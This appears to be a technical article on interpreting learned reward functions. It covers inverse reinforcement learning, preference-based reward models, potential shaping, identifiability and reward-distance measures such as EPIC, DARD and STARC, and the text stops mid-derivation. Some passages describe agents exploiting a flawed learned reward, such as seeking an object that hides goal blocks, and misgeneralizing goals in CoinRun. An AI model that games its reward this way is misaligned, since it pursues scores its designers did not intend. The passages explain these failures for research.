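# Interpreting Reward Functions Learned from Demonstrations and Preferences

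## Reward learning and the questions asked of a learned reward

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an AI system's objective from people, so that a programmer doesn't have to write it down. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A designer can write the rule that produces this reward for Go or an Atari game, but nobody knows how to write one for many other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Designers therefore collect evidence of what people want and fit a reward function to it, usually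 a neural network. The function's faults may stay hidden until an agent has been optimising it for some time. Interpreting a learned reward means working out what it gives high numbers to, preferably before an agent has optimised it for long.

### A gridworld with one goal

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a four-by-four board and moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, the top-right corner. The agent's position is the *state* and its move is the *action*. The *reward function* gives 1 to the move that enters the goal and 0 to every other move. A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

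The agent's aim is to maximise its expected *return*, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write as

G(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here π is the policy, r is the reward for a step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The shortest route takes six moves. Counting steps from zero, the reward arrives at t = 5, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A route with two extra moves has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An *optimal policy* attains the highest expected return. On this board, any policy that always moves closer to the goal is optimal, and the twenty routes such policies can take all have a return of about 0.59.

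### Rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of recovering an unknown reward function from an agent's behaviour, which the observer assumes to be optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, the agent's route to the corner is optimal if the reward on the goal square is 1 or 5, and also if the reward is 0 everywhere, because then every policy is optimal. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that prefers the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

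Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer point out that changing the reward's scale never alters the optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, an adjustment to the reward that preserves the ranking of policies. Other differences do alter the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. If the demonstrator went up the left edge and along the top, a reward with an extra −1 on the bottom-right corner fits the demonstration just as well, but it would needlessly steer a later agent away from that corner.

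People also make mistakes, and a single wasted move is enough to make "1 on the goal" fail as an explanation, if the observer insists on strict optimality. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the insistence. They modelled the demonstrator as drawing whole trajectories at random, with better ones exponentially likelier:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

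R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Many distributions over routes match the demonstrator's average use of each feature, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, hence the name. It adds no preference beyond those the averages require. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, that distribution has the exponential form.

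Fitting chooses the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each update adjusts a feature's weight according to the feature's average count in the demonstrations minus the count that the current weights predict. If drivers use more motorway than predicted, the weight on motorway rises. The process stops when the counts agree. The all-zero reward is no longer a good solution, because it makes an aimless route exactly as likely as a direct one.

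On the small board, a reward of 1 at the goal makes a particular six-move route exp(0.59 − 0.48), or 1.12, times as likely as a particular eight-move route. A reward of 10 raises the ratio to about 3.1. These weights are probabilities only when γ is 1; for other values, Gleave and Toyer use the term "discounted likelihood". Although the scale of the reward makes no difference to an optimal agent, here it represents how reliably the demonstrator picks the better route.

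Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, using a network of over 300,000 road segments and 22 features. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that predicted the fastest route matched 72.4%, and the best competing IRL model matched 77.7%. These results measure how well the models predict routes, so they don't establish whether the fitted costs are the ones the drivers had in mind.

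The formula suits worlds where actions have deterministic outcomes, and this restriction matters for everything built on it. When outcomes depend on chance, the formula can give a high probability to a lucky trajectory merely because its return was high, as if the demonstrator had chosen the outcome, so the resulting model favours risk. Gleave and Toyer therefore recommend maximum *causal* entropy, a later version that conditions each action only on what the demonstrator could know at the time.

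### Rewards from preferences

Demonstrations need someone who can do the task. Few people can show a many-jointed robot with a non-human body how to move, but most can tell which of two attempts looks better. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. To turn the answers into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model:

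P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

R_A is the undiscounted sum of the learned reward over the steps of clip A. The difference between two clips' sums gives the probability that a person prefers one to the other, just as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. The loss for a comparison is −log of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice, and training adjusts the network to make the total loss small.

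Suppose the network gives the three steps of clip A the rewards 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, a total of 2, while clip B totals 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training widens the gap between the totals a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger amount. The loss depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 5 to both or changing A's rewards to 0, 0 and 2 would leave it the same.

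Under this loss, a single careless answer can have a large effect. If the rewards of the two clips differ by 10, one mistaken answer adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which limits the loss from any one answer to about 3. Their system ran three processes at the same time: the agent practised against the current reward, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward network was refitted to all the comparisons so far. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward to write by hand.

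Developers also use the Bradley–Terry loss to train reward models for language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision process with the reward missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state is the text with that token added. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, describe how developers usually supply the reward. They take a language model and replace its final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with a small layer that outputs one number. The resulting network scores a prompt together with a complete response. Developers fit it to human choices between responses using the Bradley–Terry loss. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning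 to maximize this score minus a penalty (the KL divergence) that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those it started with. Swamy and colleagues add that Bradley–Terry is not a reasonable assumption when the data combine choices from many raters, as they must at this scale.

### Faithful, accurately explained, pursued

However a reward was learned, three things can go wrong independently. The reward may be unfaithful, ranking behaviour differently from the objective people intended. An explanation of the reward may be inaccurate, describing a computation that the reward does not perform. And the agent may pursue something other than the reward its developers trained it on.

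In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) give a clear example of an unfaithful learned reward. They trained a network to reproduce a gridworld's true reward, which is 1 when the agent covers a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network learned to output roughly 1 whenever no goal block was visible, since an agent that reaches the block hides it. The researchers confirmed this by deleting the block from the image, which brought the output close to 1. Agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as agents trained on the true one. But if the world contained an object that could remove goal blocks, the learned reward would lead the agent straight to that object.

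An explanation can be wrong even when the reward and the agent are right. Suppose that, on the earlier four-by-four board, the learned reward correctly gives 1 on the goal wherever the goal is, and the agent goes there. An analyst fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to the reward's outputs, but uses only episodes with the goal in the top-right corner. The tree may well come out as "1 for the top-right corner", which is false when the goal is elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues gave a related reason for analysing reward networks directly, which is that a simplified stand-in can leave out the failures an auditor is looking for.

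The fault can also lie with the agent alone. In CoinRun, a video game, a coin is worth 10 and everything else 0. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The game's own reward was correct, and "10 for the coin" describes it perfectly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a different team, replicated the result, and both teams found that varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues also give a way to tell this failure from an unfaithful reward. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it while doing something unintended, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on.

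### The case for studying the reward

One argument for studying the reward, even though the agent is what acts in the world, is that an objective can be much simpler than the means of reaching it. In an example Michaud and colleagues borrow from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict where the car will end up. Similarly, on the four-by-four board, the reward specifies one square, while a policy needs an entry for each of the other fifteen. A reward also remains valid after changes that make a policy useless. If the city closes a bridge on the route, the list of turns no longer works, but the goal is still to get to the airport.

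Swamy and colleagues found some evidence of this for language models. They proved that, under idealised assumptions, fitting a reward model and then optimising it gives the same result as fitting the policy directly to the preference data, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. In their experiments on summarising text, however, training a reward model first worked better. Of the several explanations they tested, the best supported was that the reward is easier to learn than the policy. They had a language model write many summaries and a reward model pick the best. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did not discernibly improve the choice. This is good evidence that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, but it covers only one task, and a reward that is easier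 to learn is not necessarily easier to interpret. Developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy, and even a small reward network is opaque to a person who inspects it.

There is also a more practical reason to examine the learned reward itself. Researchers usually check a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching how the agent behaves. If the agent does badly, the reward may be wrong, or the training may have failed to optimise a good reward, and the behaviour alone often does not show which. If the agent does well, that shows only that the reward works in the test environment. Adam Gleave and colleagues warn in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that the same reward may encourage very different behaviour in a slightly different setting. Comparing the learned reward with the true one would avoid both problems, but people learn rewards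 when no one can write the true one down.

The strength of the simplicity argument depends on the objective. "Reach the airport" fits in a sentence, but Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives in general to be too complicated to describe by hand. They hope that these objectives will stay about as complex as they are now while agents grow more capable and harder to interpret, which would make the reward easier to study than the agent. Even if this forecast is right, both could still be too complex for anyone to understand. A simple objective also does not guarantee a simple network. The goal in their gridworld can be stated in one line, but the network trained on it computed something else.

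## How rewards that look different can be equivalent, and how to simplify them

A network may also learn the intended objective in a form that people don't recognise. Many reward functions assign different rewards to individual steps but rank policies in the same order, and the training data is often not enough to tell them apart. Someone who reads the individual rewards can therefore mistake an arbitrary difference for part of the objective.

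### One objective, three sets of numbers

Consider a chain of four states: s0, s1, s2 and a goal. At each step the agent can move forward, move back or wait. Entering the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and every other action earns 0. With γ = 0.9, walking straight from s0 to the goal has a return of 0.9², or 0.81.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s'. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state, except that a state where the episode ends must get 0. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, so its values are −3, −2, −1 and 0. The reward is then 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 for the first step forward, 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 for the second, and 1 + 1 = 2 for the last. Φ can also be the optimal value of each state, the highest return an agent can get from there on, which gives 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. Then the reward is 0 for every step forward and negative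 for every other move.

| Move or plan | Original reward | Φ = −distance | Φ = optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 → s1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| s1 → s2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| s2 → goal | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Wait in s0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| s2 back to s1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.19 |
| Return for walking straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.81 | 0 |
| Return for waiting in s0 for ever | 0 | 3 | −0.81 |

The original reward is sparse over time steps because it is nonzero only once. The distance version is dense and looks like a reward for progress, with an odd bonus for waiting. The optimal-value version consists of penalties and gives nothing for reaching the goal. In all three, walking to the goal earns 0.81 more than waiting forever. In the distance version, an agent that collects the 0.3 waiting bonus forever gets only 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, less than the 3.81 for walking to the goal, so the bonus is not a loophole.

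### Why shaping leaves the ranking alone

The proof takes a few lines. Let sₜ be the state at time t. Over a trajectory of T steps, shaping adds this to the return:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)) + … + (γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle of the sum appears twice with opposite signs, so these terms cancel. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is 0 if the episode has ended, because end states have zero potential. If the episode goes on forever, the term shrinks to zero because γ is less than 1. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. On the chain with Φ = −distance, that amount is 3. The argument holds under any dynamics because it doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions.

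Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. They also proved a converse, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* restates. If a term added to the reward is not potential shaping, then for some reward and some environment, adding it makes every previously optimal policy suboptimal.

The condition on end states is easy to overlook. Adding a constant c to every step is the same as shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) everywhere. This is harmless if episodes never end, but in the chain, reaching the goal ends the episode. With an extra 0.5 per step, waiting forever is worth 5 and walking to the goal about 2.2, so the agent never finishes.

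Positive rescaling also preserves the whole ranking, since it multiplies every return by the same number. Multiplying by zero gives the all-zero reward, under which all policies tie. They still tie after shaping is added to the zero reward, although the result can seem to favour some policies. For example, one shaped version of the zero reward gives 1.2, 1.1 and 1 for the chain's three forward steps and 0.3 for waiting in s0. The forward steps have higher rewards, but walking to the goal and waiting in s0 for ever both have a return of exactly 3.

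### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of this freedom remains after learning by identifying, for each kind of data, which changes to the true reward would leave the data unchanged. They assumed unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it, so the ambiguity they found is the minimum a learner faces with that kind of data.

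One of the changes that Skalse and colleagues catalogue, *S'-redistribution*, alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. If a push sends a puck to either of two squares with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1. Rewards for impossible moves can take any value, since they don't affect the average.

| Unlimited data | What they leave undetermined |
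|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the agent visits, and nearly everything about other states |
| Demonstrations by a noisy agent, such as a maximum-causal-entropy one | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution and moves that no trajectory can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of every length | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
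| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and moves that no trajectory can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of segments | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero |

People who make mistakes provide more information about their rewards than people who make none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers A to B 73% of the time reveals that A's total reward is higher by 1. An error-free judge picks A every time, whether the gap is tiny or huge. The size of the gap matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose episodes last one step, a safe action earns 1, and a gamble earns 0 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. A learned reward that lowers the 3 to 1.5 still agrees with every error-free comparison of these outcomes, but the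 gamble now averages 0.75, so the safe action looks better. Mistakes provide this extra information only if they follow the assumed formula, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and nobody expects real mistakes to follow it exactly.

To identify the reward almost completely from noisy segment comparisons, people must also answer some strange questions, such as whether a single step is better than no step at all. If all the clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both totals equally, so the answers can't reveal the constant. On a task with an end, like the chain, that constant can determine whether the agent finishes. Similarly, when people compare only responses to the same prompt, adding the same number to a reward model's scores for all the responses to one prompt doesn't change its predictions.

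Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on how the reward is used. If the agent will act in the environment where its reward was learned, most types of data in the table are enough to find an optimal policy, though error-free segment comparisons are an exception. In a new environment, the same data may not be enough. For example, if a robot's wheels never slip in simulation, the data don't constrain the reward for commanding "forward" and sliding sideways, which can happen on a wet floor. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between two environments, S'-redistribution in the first can give the action any expected reward in the second. This ambiguity arises when rewards depend on the next state, which is an argument for using a reward that depends only on the current state and action when it can express the objective.

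### Watching the same objective under different conditions

For demonstrations there is an exact account of what is missing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness of weight λ. They showed that a reward explains the agent's policy π exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

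where v is any function of states at all. Each choice of v yields one reward, and v is then the agent's value function under it. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions there are 400 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 remain free, one per state. Behaviour shows how much the agent prefers one action to another, but it mixes the immediate reward with the value of wherever the action leads.

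Watching a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor can distinguish the original reward from the distance version, because shaping that cancels at one discount factor does not cancel at another. For an agent on the chain with γ = 0.5, walking to the goal beats waiting by 0.25 under the original reward. Under the distance version, whose extra terms cancel only at γ = 0.9, the difference is 2.25 − 0.6 = 1.65. A noisy agent with γ = 0.5 would therefore wait much less under the distance version, so its behaviour reveals which reward it has. Cao and colleagues proved that two agents are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if their discount factors or their environments' dynamics differ in a suitable way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for this condition that a computer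 can run. A matrix made from the two environments must have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. This is one less than the number of unknown values, which is 2n (one for each state and agent), because no observation of behaviour can determine the added constant.

A deadline can also help identify the reward. On its last step an agent has no future to consider, so its choices depend only on immediate rewards and any known final reward. Its choices on earlier steps also depend on the rewards that follow. Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour up to a known deadline can determine a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant, provided that the agent's possible routes are varied enough.

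A learner who can design the environments does better still. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm that repeatedly chooses what happens after each action and watches how the agent behaves. It recovers the reward as fully as theory allows, and the number of experiments it needs grows only logarithmically. Few learners can change how their demonstrator's environment works, so Amin and Singh also studied choosing from a fixed set of environments, where a greedy choice is close to the best.

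These theorems assume that the observer knows the policies and discount factors exactly. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations still have one solution, but a small error in the estimated policies can cause a large error in the reward. A person's discount factor also can't be observed directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens when the discount factors are unknown. In a toy problem with two experts, each pair of discount factors tested had exactly one reward, up to a constant, that reproduced both experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. A reward can therefore be the only one that fits the assumed discount factors, and match the demonstrations perfectly, but still be wrong.

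### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Given two rewards, one would like a number for how much they differ in substance. Subtracting them move by move won't do, as the columns of the chain's table show. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which first converts each reward R into a canonical form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

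C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. The formula takes the reward for a move, subtracts the average reward for moves out of s, adds γ times the average for moves out of s', and subtracts γ times the overall average. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for those moves cancels the change.

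We can check this on the chain. With Φ = −distance, shaping adds 1.2 to the first step forward. If each of the four states is equally likely to be drawn, shaping adds an average of 1.65 to moves out of s0, 0.65 to moves out of s1 and 0.15 across all moves. Shaping's total contribution under the formula is therefore 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.65 − 1.65 − 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.

Next, EPIC takes a sample of moves and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for a reward and its negative. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance. Since two different reward functions can be at distance 0, EPIC is a *pseudometric* and not a metric, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

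EPIC can detect differences between rewards that don't show in an agent's behaviour. On a small grid, the EPIC researchers compared one reward that pays an agent to follow a path with another that puts a cliff beside the path. If moves always succeed, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so they would look the same to someone watching a trained agent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, the cliff reward makes a detour worthwhile, and the optimal policies differ.

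The distance also predicted training results in a maze where an agent must get around a wall. A reward network trained on correct reward labels was 0.04 from the true reward, and one trained on preferences was 0.07 away. Agents trained on them scored −5.5 and −5.6 on the true reward, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two rewards from adversarial IRL, a method that trains a reward network and an agent against each other, were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and agents trained on them from scratch scored −27 and −31. The pattern held with the wall in a different position.

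However, a distance computed from sampled moves cannot detect a fault in a region that the sample misses. The researchers built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near a decoy state far from the usual routes, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.02 when measured on random moves and practically 0 on an expert's moves, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two.

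EPIC has another weakness, which particularly affects learned rewards. It draws states independently, so it evaluates the reward on moves that cannot happen, such as a jump from s0 straight to the goal. A network has no training data on such moves, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The paper's distance, DARD, stays close to moves that can occur by drawing each next state from a model of the environment.

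In a simulation where an agent steers between bouncing balls, one network learned to copy a shaped version of the true reward. Agents trained on the copy did as well as agents trained on the shaped original, but EPIC put the copy 0.69 from the true reward, about as far as an unrelated reward. DARD put it at 0.03. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC wrongly rated a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than a copied one, although agents trained on the preference reward scored 33 and those trained on the copy scored 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, but by a small margin (0.050 for the copy and 0.064 for the preference reward).

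DARD's drawback is that it assumes the dynamics will stay the same. EPIC deliberately includes impossible moves because a change of environment could make them possible. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot takes very short steps towards a goal. Small errors in the network then outweigh the real differences in reward.

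Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, went further and removed S'-redistribution as well as shaping. In a fixed environment these two changes and positive rescaling are the only ones that preserve the ranking of all policies, so nothing harmless is left over. One of their canonical forms is

C(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy and S' is the next state that the environment produces. If the fixed policy on the chain is to walk straight to the goal, all three columns of the table turn into the last one, the list of penalties. A STARC distance then divides each canonical reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are.

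This distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in the given environment. A small distance also guarantees low *regret*, the return an agent loses under one reward by optimising the other. The worst possible loss is then a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, some policy change that looks like an improvement under the second reward is guaranteed to lose a large fraction of that gap under the first. EPIC lacks this guarantee for large distances, since it gives a positive distance to some pairs of rewards that rank all policies identically. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

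In larger environments, researchers can only estimate STARC distances, and the estimates can be far off. On a robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and its own shaped version, where the exact answer is 0. Their estimate for the negated reward was 1.71, and all the rewards they tried fell in the expected order. The estimates were therefore usable for ranking rewards, even though the individual values were meaningless on their own.

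Each of these distances compares two rewards. In a benchmark, one of them can be the true reward, but in ordinary use no true reward is available. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests comparing many learned rewards with one another and trusting the largest cluster, because several methods arrived at it. This agreement is weak evidence when the methods share training data, because they can also share its errors. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, concede that EPIC may help to group learned rewards but cannot show that any of them is correct. They instead use equivalence to make a single reward easier for a person to read.

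### Simplifying a reward before looking at it

Their idea is to search all the shaped versions of a learned reward for the simplest, and show people that one. Formally, the program looks for the potential Φ that minimises

J(r'), where r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The cost J is a proxy for how hard the reward is to read. Jenner and Gleave tried a sparsity cost, which is the average of |r'| or of log(1 + |r'|) over a set of moves, and a smoothness cost, which applies the same formulas to the change in reward from one step to the next. A sparse reward lets the reader ignore most moves, and a smooth one lets the reader follow a trend. Gradient descent adjusts the potential, which is a table or a small network. The program only needs to evaluate r, so it doesn't matter how r works inside or what data it came from. The search leaves out rescaling because it could otherwise push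 either cost towards zero just by shrinking the numbers.

They first tested the program on rewards whose simple form they knew. On a ten-by-ten grid, the original reward was 1 on a goal square and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it by shaping it with the distance to the goal, with the negative of that distance, and with random potentials, which made it look jumbled when plotted. The program recovered something close to the original in each case. It also recovered a reward that favours a diagonal path to the goal, which isn't sparse over states but is still much simpler than its disguised versions.

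Simplification worked less well on learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on the same grid tasks, some from simulated preferences and others by adversarial IRL on expert demonstrations. Simplification tended to make the goal stand out a little more in the preference-based rewards, but the pictures remained very noisy. The adversarial IRL rewards were even further from the true reward.

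They then used mountain car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They simulated preferences from the true reward and, to imitate people who give credit for progress, from a version shaped by the optimal value function. In both cases the simplified reward was easier to follow over an episode than the learned one, especially in the shaped case, and the sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost. A good deal of noise remained here too.

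Jenner and Gleave conclude that the leftover noise probably shows real errors in the learned rewards, not complicated shaping that the search failed to undo. When they shaped mountain car's true reward themselves, the program recovered it exactly, apart from a constant, for two simple potentials, and simplified it considerably for a more complex one. On the grid, the potential was a table with a free entry for every state, so it could represent any shaping. The errors may not be serious, since in the EPIC maze a preference-based reward that differed measurably from the true reward still trained agents nearly as well. Some of the noise may also be harmless in one fixed environment, where changes other than shaping can preserve the optimal policy too. Searching over those changes as well could remove more of the noise, but the simplified reward might describe the wrong behaviour once the dynamics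 change.

Equivalence also has a practical limit, because rewards with the same optimal policy can differ in how easily an agent learns it. On the chain, an agent that starts by moving at random learns nothing from the original reward until it reaches the goal, while the distance version gives it useful feedback from the first step. If the chain is long enough, training could fail on the original reward but succeed on the distance version. An analyst who sees only the simplified reward could therefore predict the optimal behaviour correctly and still be wrong about what the trained agent does.

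How simple a reward looks also depends partly on the analyst's choices. Over the chain's eight possible moves (three forward, two back and three waits), the absolute rewards add up to 1 for the original and 0.63 for the optimal-value version. The sparsity cost is therefore lower for the optimal-value version, a list of penalties with five non-zero entries, than for the original, which has one. The choice of moves matters even more. If the average covers only the three correct steps, the optimal-value version costs 0, and the display is blank even though the reward has a definite goal. This is a concern for the mountain-car plots, which show expert trajectories, because Jenner and Gleave computed the cost on the same kind of data that they plotted. Their potentials there were small networks or linear functions, though, which limits how much of the real reward a potential could cancel. They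 recommend showing people the results of several cost functions, because a reward can be easy to understand without being sparse or smooth.

Later work applies a similar preference for simplicity when first choosing a reward to explain behaviour. (Penalising large weights during learning has a related effect.) Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a demonstrator whose reward may change over time, which adds a free number for every state at every time step. Among the rewards that explain the policy, they pick the one that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last time step, extending each stretch of time for as long as one unchanging reward can account for it, then starting a new stretch. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time. They also look for the reward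 that needs the fewest features, a harder problem that they solve approximately.

Jenner and Gleave start from a learned reward and preserve its ranking of policies under any dynamics, whereas Shehab and colleagues start from a policy and preserve only that policy in its own environment, which gives their method more freedom to simplify the reward. If a demonstrator's aims drifted a little at every step, the algorithm could return a reward that changes less often than those aims did but reproduces the behaviour just as well.

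## Why rewards learned from demonstrations become sparse

Many learning rules are biased toward simple rewards, so their output contains zeros before anyone tries to simplify it. The reward can be sparse over states, time steps or features. On a board with one rewarded square, the reward is sparse over states because every other square earns 0. If the episode ends at the goal, the reward is also sparse over time steps, since the agent collects it once. If the agent can stay at the goal, it collects the reward on every remaining step. A reward equal to minus the distance to the goal is dense over states and time steps but sparse over features, because it puts weight on only one of possibly many features. IRL methods mostly produce zeros over states or features, and the demonstrator's route then determines how often a non-zero reward arrives.

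### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts with an observer who knows the demonstrator's whole policy and the effects of every action. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a list R with one number per state. Action names are arbitrary, so the observer can use a₁ for whatever the demonstrator does in each state. Each row of the matrix P_a1 gives the probabilities of the next state after taking a₁ in one state, and P_a is the same matrix for another action a.

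The value V of each state under the demonstrator's policy is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP_a1V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better states on average. The current state's reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows. What remains is P_a1V ≥ P_aV for every action a. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

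(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The inequality must hold in every state and for every alternative action. It is necessary and sufficient, but it rules out very little. Any constant reward satisfies it, including R = 0.

### A programme that produces exact zeros

To choose among the rewards that satisfy the condition, Ng and Russell maximised

Σₛ min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)⁻¹R] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

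subject to the condition itself and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max. The bracket is the margin by which the demonstrated action beats an alternative in state s, and the minimum picks out the next-best action. The bound R_max is needed because doubling the reward would otherwise double every margin. The last term is λ times the L1 norm of R, which is the sum of its absolute values. Everything here is linear or piecewise linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the best R. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, gives a variant that adds up the margins over all the alternative actions.

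The chain from the previous section shows where the zeros come from. Suppose now that the agent can only move forward or wait, collects R(s) on every step it spends in s, and stays at the goal once it arrives. With γ = 0.9, the margins of moving forward over waiting are

- in s2: R(goal) − R(s2)
- in s1: 0.9R(goal) + 0.1R(s2) − R(s1)
- in s0: 0.81R(goal) + 0.09R(s2) + 0.1R(s1) − R(s0)

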